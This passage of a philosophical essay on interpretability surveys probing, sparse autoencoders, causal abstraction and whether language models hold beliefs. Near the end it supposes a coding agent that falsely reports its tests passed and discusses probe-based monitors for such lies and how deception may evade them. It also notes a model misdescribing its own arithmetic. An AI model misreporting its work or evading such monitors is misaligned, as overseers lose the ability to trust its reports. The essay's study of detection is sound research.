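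Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. Linear probes got about 20% of squares wrong. Probes with a hidden layer got as few as 1.7% wrong, but roughly a quarter wrong on an untrained network, so the low error was not due to the probes alone. The network seemed to encode the board in a complicated way. Nanda and colleagues soon found a simpler explanation in the choice of labels. When they trained linear probes to predict whether a disc belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, the error fell to about 1%. This encoding makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves, because the same calculation works for each. The result also shows that a probe can fail simply because the experimenter chose the wrong property.

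To test whether the network uses the information the probe detects, Li and colleagues changed the activations until the probe's output showed a flipped disc, then compared the network's predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.7 errors per board without the change and about 0.1 with it. The edits worked equally well for positions that no sequence of legal moves can produce. The network can't have memorised the legal moves for those positions, so the activations must affect its predictions systematically.

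Later studies found less order than these results suggested. An analysis from 2024 that Millière and Buckner cite describes the network's knowledge of the board as a "bag of heuristics", a large collection of local and sometimes conflicting rules whose combined output is usually right. One rule is that if A4 is the latest move in the list and B4 doesn't appear before it, B4 is empty. This doesn't contradict the editing experiments, because a network can build an accurate record of the board from untidy rules and then use it.

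Othello is also an unusually easy case, because the list of moves determines the position on the board. Texts about Poland don't determine what its capital is in the same way, and they can be false.

### Orbits without gravity

Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that predicts well has found the law behind its data. They trained a transformer on the paths of planets in simulated solar systems, and it learned to predict later positions very accurately. They then trained it a little further to output the force on each planet. According to Newton, this force is

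$$F = \frac{G\,m_1 m_2}{r^2}$$

where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the masses of the planet and its star, $r$ is the distance between them, and $G$ is a constant. The network's forces were poor. When the researchers searched for the formula that best summarised them, they got a complicated expression with no physical sense, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The same search recovered Newton's law from a simple predictor that had access to the true masses and positions.

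It is easy to see how a network could manage without the law. A planet on a circular orbit turns through the same angle θ in every time step, so its next position is 2 cos θ times its present position, minus its previous one. If θ is 60°, 2 cos θ is 1, and a planet that goes from (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.87) will go next to (−0.5, 0.87). A network that estimated θ from the earlier positions would never need a mass or a force. (Real orbits are ellipses, so the network must do something more complicated.)

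Vafa and colleagues ran a similar test on Othello networks, training them further to output the whole board. The boards were often wrong, but many of the wrong boards allowed the same next moves as the right ones. The networks had apparently learned to group positions by the moves available next, which is all their original training rewarded.

These experiments measure which new tasks a network learns easily, and a network could contain a representation of force that the extra training did not use. Even then, the network would not be using that representation in a way that carries over to a closely related problem. The study is good evidence against inferring a grasp of the underlying law from accurate prediction. It is weaker evidence about what the network does represent, since a state can stand for a planet's angle or speed without standing for the force that keeps it in orbit.

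### Many features in few units

In larger networks, a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units by giving them overlapping directions in activation space. Suppose two units represent three features, with the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), each 120° from the others. When only the first feature is present, the activations are (1, 0). Multiplying these by each direction and adding gives readings of 1, −0.5 and −0.5. Later units that set negative values to zero then output 1, 0 and 0, which is correct. If the first two features are present, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the positive readings still identify the two features. If all three are present, the activations cancel and every reading is zero. The scheme therefore works only when few features are present at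 once.

To recover such features, researchers train a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns a dictionary of directions. It describes each pattern of activations $x$ as a sum of dictionary entries with strengths $f_i$, and its training minimises

$$\lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

where $\hat{x}$ is the reconstructed pattern. The first term penalises a bad reconstruction, and the second penalises using many entries at once. *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified* (2025) describes the aim as finding a simpler causal model of the network.

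In 2024 researchers at Anthropic extracted millions of features from the model Claude 3 Sonnet. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in many languages and in pictures, and reached its highest values only for that bridge. When the researchers amplified it, the model kept bringing up the bridge. Beckmann and Queloz recount that when the model was asked for the most caloric food at McDonald's, it answered "The Golden Gate Bridge itself". This induced error is evidence that the feature has suitable effects. But amplifying a feature beyond its normal range reveals less about its role in ordinary use than removing it would.

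Researchers dispute whether dictionaries contain the network's own features. An entry for words beginning with *s* may fail to respond to *short* because a more specific entry for *short* responds instead. In 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues found that dictionaries trained on transformers with random weights also contain entries that look meaningful. Some of the apparent meaning must therefore come from the text and not from anything the network has learned.

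### Adding 36 and 59

Dictionaries let researchers trace a calculation through a large model. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum at about 92. Another used the final digits, 6 and 9, to compute that the sum ends in 5. Together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the school method of adding 6 and 9, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens.

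The reply describes a correct way to add, but the trace showed no such procedure. Presumably the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations, and learned to add by whatever method worked in training. Quine held that a rule guides someone's behavior only if they can state it. The rule in this model's reply differs from the one it follows, so the reply is poor evidence of how the model adds.

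Other studies point to a mixture of methods. Yaniv Nikankin and colleagues (2024) found units in language models that respond to simple patterns, such as the result falling between 150 and 180, and raise the probability of every answer that fits. The right answer fits the most patterns, although no unit computes the sum. Subhash Kantamneni and Max Tegmark (2025) reported that language models also represent numbers as points on circles, with periods such as 10 and 100, and argued that the models add by the clock method.

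Partial heuristics can together amount to a rule. If the estimate always narrowed the answer to ten consecutive whole numbers, the last digit would identify the right one, because exactly one of the ten ends in any given digit, such as 5. Whether the heuristics amount to a rule therefore depends on how reliable the estimate is for longer or less familiar numbers.

### Putnam's stone

All these studies match a network with a description, such as a board or a method of addition. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that such matches are too easy to find. Suppose a simple machine alternates between two states, A and B. A stone lying in the sun gets slightly warmer each minute, so it passes through four different physical states in four minutes. If we call the first and third of these A and the second and fourth B, the stone goes through A, B, A, B, and each state causes the next. We can map almost any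 physical system to any computation if we choose the groups to suit the case. John Searle made the same point by saying that the wall behind him was running a word processor.

The usual reply is that a real computer would also have handled other inputs correctly, whereas the stone's mapping covers only what actually happened. David Chalmers added that the separate parts of a computation must correspond to separate parts of the system. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) develops this reply into a definition. A system implements an algorithm if we can redescribe its states so that changing them has the same effects as the matching changes in the algorithm.

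Researchers test trained networks for representations by swapping values between inputs. For example, the text *Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to* should continue with *Juana*. One algorithm for completing such texts first records whether the giver was named first or second, and then outputs the other person's name. If we replace this record with one from a text in which the first person gives, the algorithm outputs *Kristi*. A network implements this algorithm if swapping the corresponding part of its activations always changes its answer in the same way as swapping the record changes the algorithm's output.

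Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this test is also too easy to pass if any redescription is allowed. Their theorem assumes, among other things, that the network solves the task, that its activations preserve all information about the input, and that some pattern of activations in each layer can produce each output. Under these assumptions, every algorithm for the task has a redescription under which the network implements it perfectly. This is because the redescription can itself reconstruct the input from the activations, calculate the value that the algorithm would record, and, after a swap, choose activations that lead to the required answer.

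In their experiments, Sutter and colleagues used a flexible neural network as the redescription and matched the algorithm for texts like the one about Juana with language models whose weights were still random. The swaps came out right 100% of the time, although these models can't complete the texts. The researchers also found matches for two small trained models that had never learned the task. Success in the swapping test is therefore not evidence of a mechanism unless the redescriptions are limited in some way.

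### Which redescriptions should count?

The most common limit is to allow only linear redescriptions, which treat each variable in the algorithm as a direction or a flat region in activation space. This is reasonable because every unit in the next layer starts by taking a weighted sum of activations, so it can pick out a direction in one step. In the 2025 experiments, linear redescriptions also became more successful during training, roughly in line with the model's own ability. But the assumption fails in some small recurrent networks, which store the order of a list in the sizes of their activation patterns, with symbols in different positions sharing a direction. *How are linear representations learned?* (2026) also reports that concepts in realistic networks line up with single directions only approximately.

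A linear limit also lets in too much. Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, looked for a rule that no English speaker follows, that masculine subjects take singular verbs and feminine subjects plural ones. Simple arithmetic shows how a search can "find" it. Suppose one unit, *x*, is −1 for *the man* and 1 for *the woman* but has no effect on anything later. Another unit, *y*, controls the verb, with negative values for *is* and positive values for *are*. Both subjects are singular, so *y* is −1 for both. Now redescribe the two units by *u* = *x* and *v* = *y* − *x*, and swap *u* between the two sentences:

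| Subject | (*x*, *y*) | (*u*, *v*) | (*u*, *v*) after the swap | (*x*, *y*) after the swap | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the man | (−1, −1) | (−1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | are |
| the woman | (1, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) | (−1, −3) | is |

Replacing the value of *u* for *the man* with its value for *the woman* produces a plural verb, as the absurd rule requires. But the network itself never connects gender with the verb. The redescription does this by joining a direction that separates the inputs to an unrelated direction that changes the output. Sutter and colleagues found such "parasite features" in the language model Pythia-1b, and the swaps also worked on sentences they had not used in the search.

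An example from arithmetic is more troubling because the rule was plausible. In a widely used set of tests for interpretability methods, one hypothesis is that a model adding 27 and 64 records whether to carry a 1. Sutter and colleagues found a feature in Llama 3.1-8B that behaves like this record. Replacing its value with the one from a sum without a carry changes the model's answer from 91 to 81. But when they removed the feature, the model's accuracy on two-digit sums fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%, about as much as when they removed a random part of the same size. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't normally use the feature to add, though it isn't conclusive, since models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

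Other proposed limits are philosophical. One allows only natural groupings of physical states, which would exclude Putnam's, but nobody has a precise account of naturalness that applies to activation spaces. Another requires that the states already have the right contents. This would help if we had an independent theory of content, but on many theories a state gets its content partly from its causal role, which the redescription was supposed to identify.

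Geiger and colleagues prefer to distinguish between a network implementing an algorithm and the algorithm explaining the network's behaviour. They are inclined to accept that a network implements, in a thin sense, any algorithm that some redescription fits, because the redescription would let someone control the network. An explanation should do more, in particular predict what the network will do with new inputs. The match with random language models does not meet this requirement, because when Sutter and colleagues tested a redescription on names that were not in its training data, it mostly failed.

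This seems the most principled of the limits, since it follows from what explanations are for. But the parasite features show that using new sentences of the same kind is not enough. The redescription should also pick out something the network relies on when nobody is interfering with it. Researchers can check this by removing the feature, as with the carry, or by examining the geometry. For genuine grammatical number, the direction that separates singular from plural subjects can line up with the direction that changes the verb, whereas for the parasite features the two were at right angles. The clock algorithm does well by this standard, because its frequencies are visible in the weights and the network performs worse without them.

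Requiring an algorithm to predict new cases also affects whether we can say a network misrepresents something. If we always prefer the algorithm that fits a network perfectly, with exceptions such as *lens* written in, no network ever misrepresents anything. Geiger and colleagues conclude that a network can misrepresent something only if we sometimes prefer a less accurate algorithm, perhaps because it is simpler or because further training would bring the network closer to it. A simpler algorithm often predicts new cases better, but not where the exception is real, as it is with *lens*.

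### Three readings of a flipped disc

When Li and colleagues changed certain activations in the Othello network, its predicted moves changed to those that would be legal with one disc flipped. A realist, a deflationist and an eliminativist could all accept this result.

A realist such as Shea would say that training preserved these activations because they correspond to the discs. Legal moves depend on the discs, so a network that tracks them predicts better. On this view, the activations represent the discs, and the edited network misrepresents one of them. Vafa and colleagues' results might persuade the realist to accept a narrower content, about the discs only as far as they affect the next move. The realist would hold that there is a right answer about which content the activations have, and would look for it in the history of the network's training.

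A deflationist such as Egan would treat the activations and their effects as objective, and the claim that they represent the board as a gloss for someone who wants to know how the network makes legal moves. An engineer who wants to make the network smaller might instead describe the same activations in terms of the earlier moves that produce them. Either description would be acceptable, but it would be a mistake to say that the activations represent the weather.

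An eliminativist about all representations would say that adding a list of numbers to the activations changed a list of probabilities. She still needs to explain why the short description "what is legal on the altered board" predicts the results of so many edits, including those for impossible boards. She can answer that activations and legal moves are regularly related, that anyone can state and use this relation, and that nothing further follows from saying that the activations *stand for* discs. Churchland, who rejects beliefs but not representations, could side with the realist.

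More successful edits would not change the realist's, the deflationist's or the eliminativist's view, since each already allows for edits to succeed. But all three views would be in trouble if the board turned out to be a parasite feature. The realist would lose the function that was supposed to give the activations their content, and the deflationist would have no mechanism for the gloss to describe. Even the eliminativist would have to withdraw her claim that these activations cause the network's ordinary moves.

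## Whether a language model knows or believes anything

A network can represent a statement without believing it. To imitate someone who thinks the Earth is flat, a language model has to work out what that person would say, so activations that represent *the Earth is flat* don't show that the model believes it. To believe something is to treat it as true, combine it with other beliefs and act on the result. Knowledge also requires truth and some reliability or justification. Suppose researchers edit a model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome, and all its other answers change to match. The model may then believe that the tower is in Rome, but it can't know this, because the tower is in Paris.

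### Four standards for a belief

Economists can pay people in a way that rewards them for reporting their beliefs honestly. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, give the example of the Brier score. Someone announces a probability *x* for a statement, and we pay them 1 − (1 − *x*)² dollars if the statement turns out true and 1 − *x*² if it turns out false. A person who thinks the statement is 70% likely can expect 79 cents from announcing 0.7, 75 cents from announcing 0.9, and 70 cents from claiming to be certain, so they expect to earn the most by reporting their actual belief. This doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and may not care about it. But researchers can read and change all of a model's activations. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a state that tags sentences as true or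 false and that the model uses to produce its output.

They count such a state as belief-like to the degree that it meets four standards:

- Accuracy: the tags are mostly right where we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: the tags fit together logically. A model that tags *Paris is in France* as true should tag *Paris is not in France* as false, and harmless rewording should make no difference.
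- Uniformity: the same way of reading the tags works for cities, numbers and every other subject.
- Use: the model relies on the tags in producing its output, as a believer relies on beliefs.

Accuracy is weak evidence by itself because researchers can measure it only on settled facts, and true statements of these facts share many other properties. For example, most are easy to verify online, and most Westerners believe them. Coherence is also too weak, since a state that tracked truth in an imaginary world would be perfectly coherent.

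To illustrate how to test whether a model uses a representation of truth, Herrmann and Levinstein imagine telling a model that it is raining and offering it an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then push its activations for *umbrellas help keep people dry* towards "false". If the model now picks the newspaper, it was probably using the true-or-false tag to choose. Such tests are harder to design than tests of grammar, where a plural subject calls for a plural verb, because what a model writes also depends on its goals. A model whose goal is to inform people and one whose goal is to deceive them both do better with true beliefs, but they will write different things.

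Herrmann and Levinstein include uniformity largely because it makes a state useful to investigators. They accept that a model could track truth in different ways for different subjects and still have beliefs in some sense. A realist about beliefs could reasonably drop the uniformity standard, because nobody has shown that people store beliefs about faces in the same way as beliefs about numbers.

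### Truth probes and the word "not"

In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to distinguish true statements from false ones using a language model's activations. Their statements contained no negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added negations, the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%.

This example shows how a probe can be both accurate and incoherent. Suppose truth affects a model's activations along two directions. True statements have positive values on the first direction and false ones negative. The second direction works the same way, except that the sign flips when the statement contains "not". The two directions separate true from false statements identically when "not" is absent, so a probe trained only on such statements weights each direction according to its strength. In the table, the second direction is stronger in an early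 layer and the first is stronger in a middle layer.

| Statement | Early layer | Probe's score | Middle layer | Probe's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | (1, 2) | 5 | (2, 1) | 5 |
| Paris is in Australia | (−1, −2) | −5 | (−2, −1) | −5 |
| Paris is not in Australia | (1, −2) | −3 | (2, −1) | 3 |
| Paris is not in France | (−1, 2) | 3 | (−2, 1) | −3 |

In the early layer, the probe correctly labels every statement without "not", so it meets the accuracy requirement on its training data. But it badly fails the coherence requirement, because it labels both *Paris is in France* and *Paris is not in France* as true. In the middle layer, the probe labels all four statements correctly.

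In *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026) tested probes on Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers. From layer 4 onwards, a probe trained on statements like *The city of Paris is in France* was nearly perfect on new statements of the same kind. But from layer 4 to layer 10 it ranked negated statements almost exactly backwards, and it ranked them correctly only in the middle layers.

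Poulis and colleagues also tested whether probes carry over to harder statements. Their measure is the chance that a probe scores a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing gives 0.5. One task used statements such as *Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund*. On these statements, a probe trained on the same task scored 0.82, while one trained on a version with only two cities scored 0.57. The activations therefore contain information about whether the longer statements are true, but mostly not along the direction that works for the shorter ones, which counts against uniformity. In arithmetic, a probe trained on equations with two operations scored below 0.65 on equations with three. The arithmetic result is hard to interpret because the models were small (2 to 9 billion parameters) and Poulis and colleagues didn't check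 whether the models could do the sums.

The truth direction also depends on the task in the prompt. When the prompt began with "Is the following correct?", the direction for simple facts was almost at right angles to the one found without the question. When the prompt included an instruction to judge the statement, a probe trained on one-step sums classified simple factual statements as true or false without error. So a model may represent truth more uniformly across kinds of statement when it is told to judge them than when it isn't.

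Some probes might pick up only the wording of a statement. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) compares earlier truth probes with a predictor that has access only to the words. Both were trained on statements comparing numbers and tested on statements about Spanish–English translation. The predictor was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, while the probes for two Llama models reached 97%. This is good evidence that the probes detect more than wording. But when the probes were trained only on statements that one number is larger than another and tested on statements that one number is smaller than another, their accuracy was 7% for the smaller Llama model and 55% for the larger. The 7% is far worse than guessing, and is what we would expect of a probe that had learned to detect whether the first number is the larger one.

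Fitting the direction to both statements and their negations helps. *Social Priors* (2026) describes a direction that researchers fitted this way to facts about cities and translations, then applied unchanged in 15 models. On new statements, it ranked a true one above a false one with a probability between 0.94 and 1.00. But at a threshold that allowed 1% false alarms, the median detection rate was only 50%. If a monitor with those rates checked 10,000 answers, 100 of them false, it would flag 50 of the false answers and 99 of the true ones.

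A direction that detects truth across subjects may still not be one the model uses. According to *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), models have both general truth directions and specific ones for different kinds of truth, and the specific ones are better for changing a model's behaviour. The general direction may be a blend of the specific ones. If truth about cities lies along one axis and truth about sums along another, a probe halfway between them detects both, even though nothing in the model responds to the blend. The general direction then does well on uniformity but poorly on use, while the specific ones do the reverse. These results leave open the possibility that language models have some beliefs, but make it unlikely that they have a single marker of truth for all subjects.

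### Representations without a steady agent

To decide whether language models have beliefs, Goldstein and Levinstein ask whether the models have the right internal representations and whether they have stable dispositions to act. In the version of their paper published in 2026, they argue that models meet five conditions drawn from different theories of representation: the models' states carry information about the world, affect behaviour, support ordinary patterns of reasoning, mirror the structure of what they represent, and result from a process of selection.

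For the condition about structure, Goldstein and Levinstein cite an experiment by Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick, who gave GPT-3 grids of zeros containing a single 1, with the direction of the 1 stated in words. After examples of north and east only, GPT-3 could also name south and west, and it could still do the task when the experimenters rotated the whole scheme. This suggests that the model had learned how the directions relate to each other, although the evidence comes from its answers, not its activations. Goldstein and Levinstein also report failures. A model that has learned that A is B may be unable to say that B is A, which would be odd in someone who believed that A is B. They grant that a robot vacuum cleaner meets some of the conditions to some degree.

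They find the evidence about action less clear. Robert Stalnaker defined believing that P as being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if P and one's other beliefs were true. On this definition, nothing can have beliefs without desires. Coding agents seem to have both. They break a goal into steps, write code, test it, and change the plan when a test fails. But their goals come from the user's prompt, and each session starts with no memory of the last.

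Goldstein and Levinstein think the most serious threat to the case that language models have beliefs is that small changes in a prompt can produce very different behaviour. One reply is that every conversation creates a separate agent with its own short-lived beliefs and desires. Another is that the model has a single steady goal, such as pleasing the user, and doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply could explain away any amount of inconsistency unless someone tests it by looking for a truth tag that stays the same while the answers change. Goldstein and Levinstein think the case for belief is easier to make on Fodor's theory that beliefs are internal states, because researchers can look for such states directly. They still consider the current evidence for truth tags inconclusive.

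Beckmann and Queloz ask instead about understanding, which they divide into three tiers. A model has conceptual understanding when one feature unites many appearances of the same thing, as the Golden Gate Bridge feature does. It has state-of-the-world understanding when it links such features into facts, for example through a weight that activates *in San Francisco* whenever the bridge feature is active, or when it tracks a changing situation, such as the state of an Othello board. It has principled understanding when a compact mechanism replaces a list of memorised facts, as in the network that adds by rotating around a circle. They add that models often run several mechanisms in parallel, which makes their understanding very different from ours.

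The second tier comes closest to belief but isn't belief. A model that predicts text well will also link *Santa Claus* to *the North Pole*, presumably through the same kind of weight. The link explains why the model mentions the North Pole, but to believe that Santa lives there, the model would have to treat the link as it treats facts, for example by relying on it when someone asks who really lives in the Arctic.

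### Chalmers's log of thoughts

In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), David Chalmers set the more ambitious goal of reading a system's propositional attitudes from its internal workings. He calls the central task thought logging: keeping a running record of what the system believes, what it wants, and how likely it takes various things to be. An entry for a coding agent might record that the agent wants the tests to pass but thinks there is a 90% chance they will fail. Features alone don't provide enough information for such entries. An active Golden Gate Bridge feature shows that the bridge is relevant, but not what the model thinks about it, or whether it thinks anything about it.

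To write the log, we must be able to sort a network's states into kinds such as belief and desire, and to express in a sentence what each state is about. Churchland would deny that we can do either, because he thinks that belief and desire belong to a false theory and that a position in a space of thousands of dimensions contains far more than any sentence can convey. Chalmers could answer that a log doesn't have to resemble what it records. A ship's log describes a storm in words, although the storm contains none. But the analogy holds only if the network's log describes something real. A fair test would be whether we can predict the model's next actions better from the log than from an equally short description of its activations.

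Egan could accept the log but treat its entries as glosses, so two engineers with different purposes could keep different logs of the same activations without either being wrong. A log with separate entries also assumes that the model's beliefs are functionally discrete, at least while they are active.

### Two ways to explain a mind away

Many people find it natural to treat a chatbot as having a mind. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025), in *Deflating Deflationism*, examine two kinds of argument that they are wrong to do so. (The "deflationism" of the title is the denial that language models have minds. It isn't Egan's view, which is about content in people as well as machines.)

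The first kind starts from failures:

1. A model with a certain ability should succeed at every task for which that ability is enough.
2. The model fails at some such task.
3. So the ability is no longer the best explanation of its successes, and we should be less confident that the model has it.

A tutor might reason this way about a student who does well on the tutor's own arithmetic tests but no better than chance on anyone else's.

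Grzankowski and colleagues reply that failures can have other causes. Language models notoriously miscount the letters in *strawberry*, but a model may receive the word in chunks, such as *str*, *aw* and *berry*, so the mistake is more like poor eyesight than an inability to count. People also have predictable lapses. Asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, many answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Models have made a similar mistake with an old riddle. A boy's father dies in a car crash, and the surgeon says, "I can't operate – that boy is my son!" The traditional answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother, and models gave that answer even when the story said that the mother had died.

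Critics also have to say which features of human belief are necessary for belief. For example, people usually feel uncomfortable when evidence contradicts their beliefs. The absence of this discomfort in models counts against their having beliefs only if it is part of what belief is, rather than just a fact about people.

These replies are sound, but a defender who explains every failure as a lapse makes the ability impossible to test. Evidence from inside the model can help tell lapses from ignorance. Poulis and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Kevin Liu and others in which truth probes sometimes gave different answers from the model, and were often better calibrated when the model was uncertain. If a model answers wrongly but its activations indicate the right answer, the error looks like a lapse, whereas ignorance is more likely if no trace of the right answer can be found.

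The second kind of argument appeals to how the model came about or how it works. In one version, we don't need to talk about beliefs, because training to predict the next word already explains the model's behaviour. Grzankowski and colleagues answer that this works only if the two explanations compete and the one from training is better. Often they don't compete. Explaining a person's action by their neurons doesn't show that they had no reason for it, and predicting the word after *All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is* is itself a reasoning task. The explanation from training also isn't always better, because it would fit any output equally well, whereas if we say that a model can keep track of other people's false beliefs, we predict that it will pass new tests of that ability.

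They concede that when a model reports conscious experiences, its training on people's reports of theirs is probably enough to explain why. The same caution applies when a model describes its own reasoning. Claude 3.5 Haiku, for example, gave a mistaken account of how it did addition.

In another version of the argument, a system with the wrong history can't have a mind at all. Emily Bender and colleagues argued that models can't understand language because their training never involved sharing thoughts with a listener. Grzankowski and colleagues reply that models may learn to represent what people think, especially when people's ratings guide the training. They also say nobody has shown that understanding requires a particular history. Herrmann and Levinstein add that people track many truths even though evolution selected them for reproducing, not for believing truths.

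Tracking truth might help a model predict text, because a document that has been right so far is more likely to be right in its next claim. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (2025) analyses a simplified transformer that uses this pattern. A true statement changes the size of the model's activations in a way that makes its next prediction more confident, and the same change separates true statements from false ones. The separation appears even if all the training statements are true. The analysis shows how a truth signal could arise from predicting text, but it does not show that large models acquire theirs this way.

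Grzankowski and colleagues conclude that we may cautiously ascribe beliefs, desires and knowledge to models in an undemanding sense, but that we should be much more careful about ascribing consciousness. Their example of an undemanding belief is a state that has the content and causal role Fodor attributes to beliefs, but none of the emotion or self-awareness of human belief. This seems sensible, though someone still has to do the hard work of finding states that play that role.

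### What a proof leaves open

Language models do more than repeat what they have read. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, working with the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge released the proof on November 20 as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Claude can't have memorised the proof, because none existed before.

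A correct proof doesn't show which internal states produced it. Proof-checking software verifies that each step follows from earlier ones, whether the author found it by insight or by trying a million alternatives. Two networks can use different methods and still give identical answers to every addition problem, and the same could be true of two provers and their proofs. The philosophers in this dispute could also keep their views. Churchland thinks that human mathematicians prove theorems without having beliefs, and Egan would accept the mechanism behind the proof and treat the mechanism's content as a gloss. The proof is strong evidence that Claude has some mechanism for mathematical reasoning, but researchers would have to examine Claude's internal states to find out whether that mechanism includes anything like a belief that a lemma is true.

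### A model of texts

Ruyant, in *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, treats a language model as a scientific model, like a map or the equations for a pendulum. He thinks norms of appropriate use determine what such a model represents. A map of Lisbon still represents Lisbon even if a tourist uses it in Brussels. He argues that a language model therefore represents a class of appropriate texts, which its makers define by filtering the training data and rewarding some answers over others. On this view, a conversation with a chatbot is a kind of fiction, in which the user imagines a helpful assistant and the model generates what that assistant would say.

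He gives three reasons, which he grants may be debatable, for denying that the model represents the world directly: its units are often meaningless fragments, as when *undesired* becomes *und*, *es* and *ired*; it learns from texts rather than from the world; and its makers call it a model of language. None of these is strong evidence about the model's internal states. Later layers can combine fragments into a feature for a whole word or for an object such as a bridge. Learning only from texts doesn't rule out representing the world, since people represent tables although their eyes receive only light, and the name its makers use doesn't determine what the model does.

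Ruyant's main claim is about the subjects on which people may properly draw conclusions from the whole model, so it could be true even if some of the model's activations represent cities or chess positions. The two claims may even support each other, because if the makers count only true answers as appropriate, a model can predict appropriate texts better by tracking what is true.

### "The model knows this answer is false"

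Suppose a coding agent falsely reports that all its tests have passed, and a probe on its activations classifies the report as false. An investigator writes that the model knows its report is false. Her view of the mind determines what this claim commits her to.

| View | What has to be the case |
|---|---|
| Realism about beliefs | The model has a state with the content *the tests did not all pass*, which plays the role of a belief and is reliable |
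| Dennett | The model's behaviour fits that belief, for example because it goes on looking for the bug |
| Churchland | There is no belief, but the activations may represent the state of the tests |
| Egan | A state reliably varies with the test results and affects what the model does, and calling this knowledge suits the investigator's purpose |
| Eliminativism about all representations | The same state has the same causes and effects, and stands for nothing |

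Most safety uses of the claim still work on Egan's view. A monitor that flags false reports needs a state that varies reliably with whether the reports are false, whatever else we say about it. Changing that state can make the model more honest only if the state affects the output. Herrmann and Levinstein also want to check the reasons a model gives. A model that recommends candidates for a job, for example, might cite their qualifications while relying on their race. An investigator can test for this without settling what the model's activations really mean. She can change the activations that carry information about race and see whether the recommendations change.

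An accusation of lying requires more, because a liar believes that a statement is false and intends to deceive someone with it. Egan can allow an investigator to say that the model lies if this helps to predict what it does. But calling a statement a lie does not guarantee that the same probe will detect other lies. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that training after the initial word-prediction stage separates flattering falsehoods from other kinds, and warns that new forms of deception may evade even detectors trained on many examples. A realist would have to test the probe on those cases too.

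The investigator also needs to know whether the probe's tag tracks what is false or what most people would deny. The two labels fit nearly all the same examples, and Egan would say that the investigator's purpose helps to decide between them. But here the investigator wants to catch false reports, so she needs examples where the labels disagree. For instance, many people think that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon. If the probe tags that statement as true in a model that otherwise shows every sign of knowing better, it is probably tracking popular opinion, and she shouldn't rely on it to catch false reports that most people would believe.
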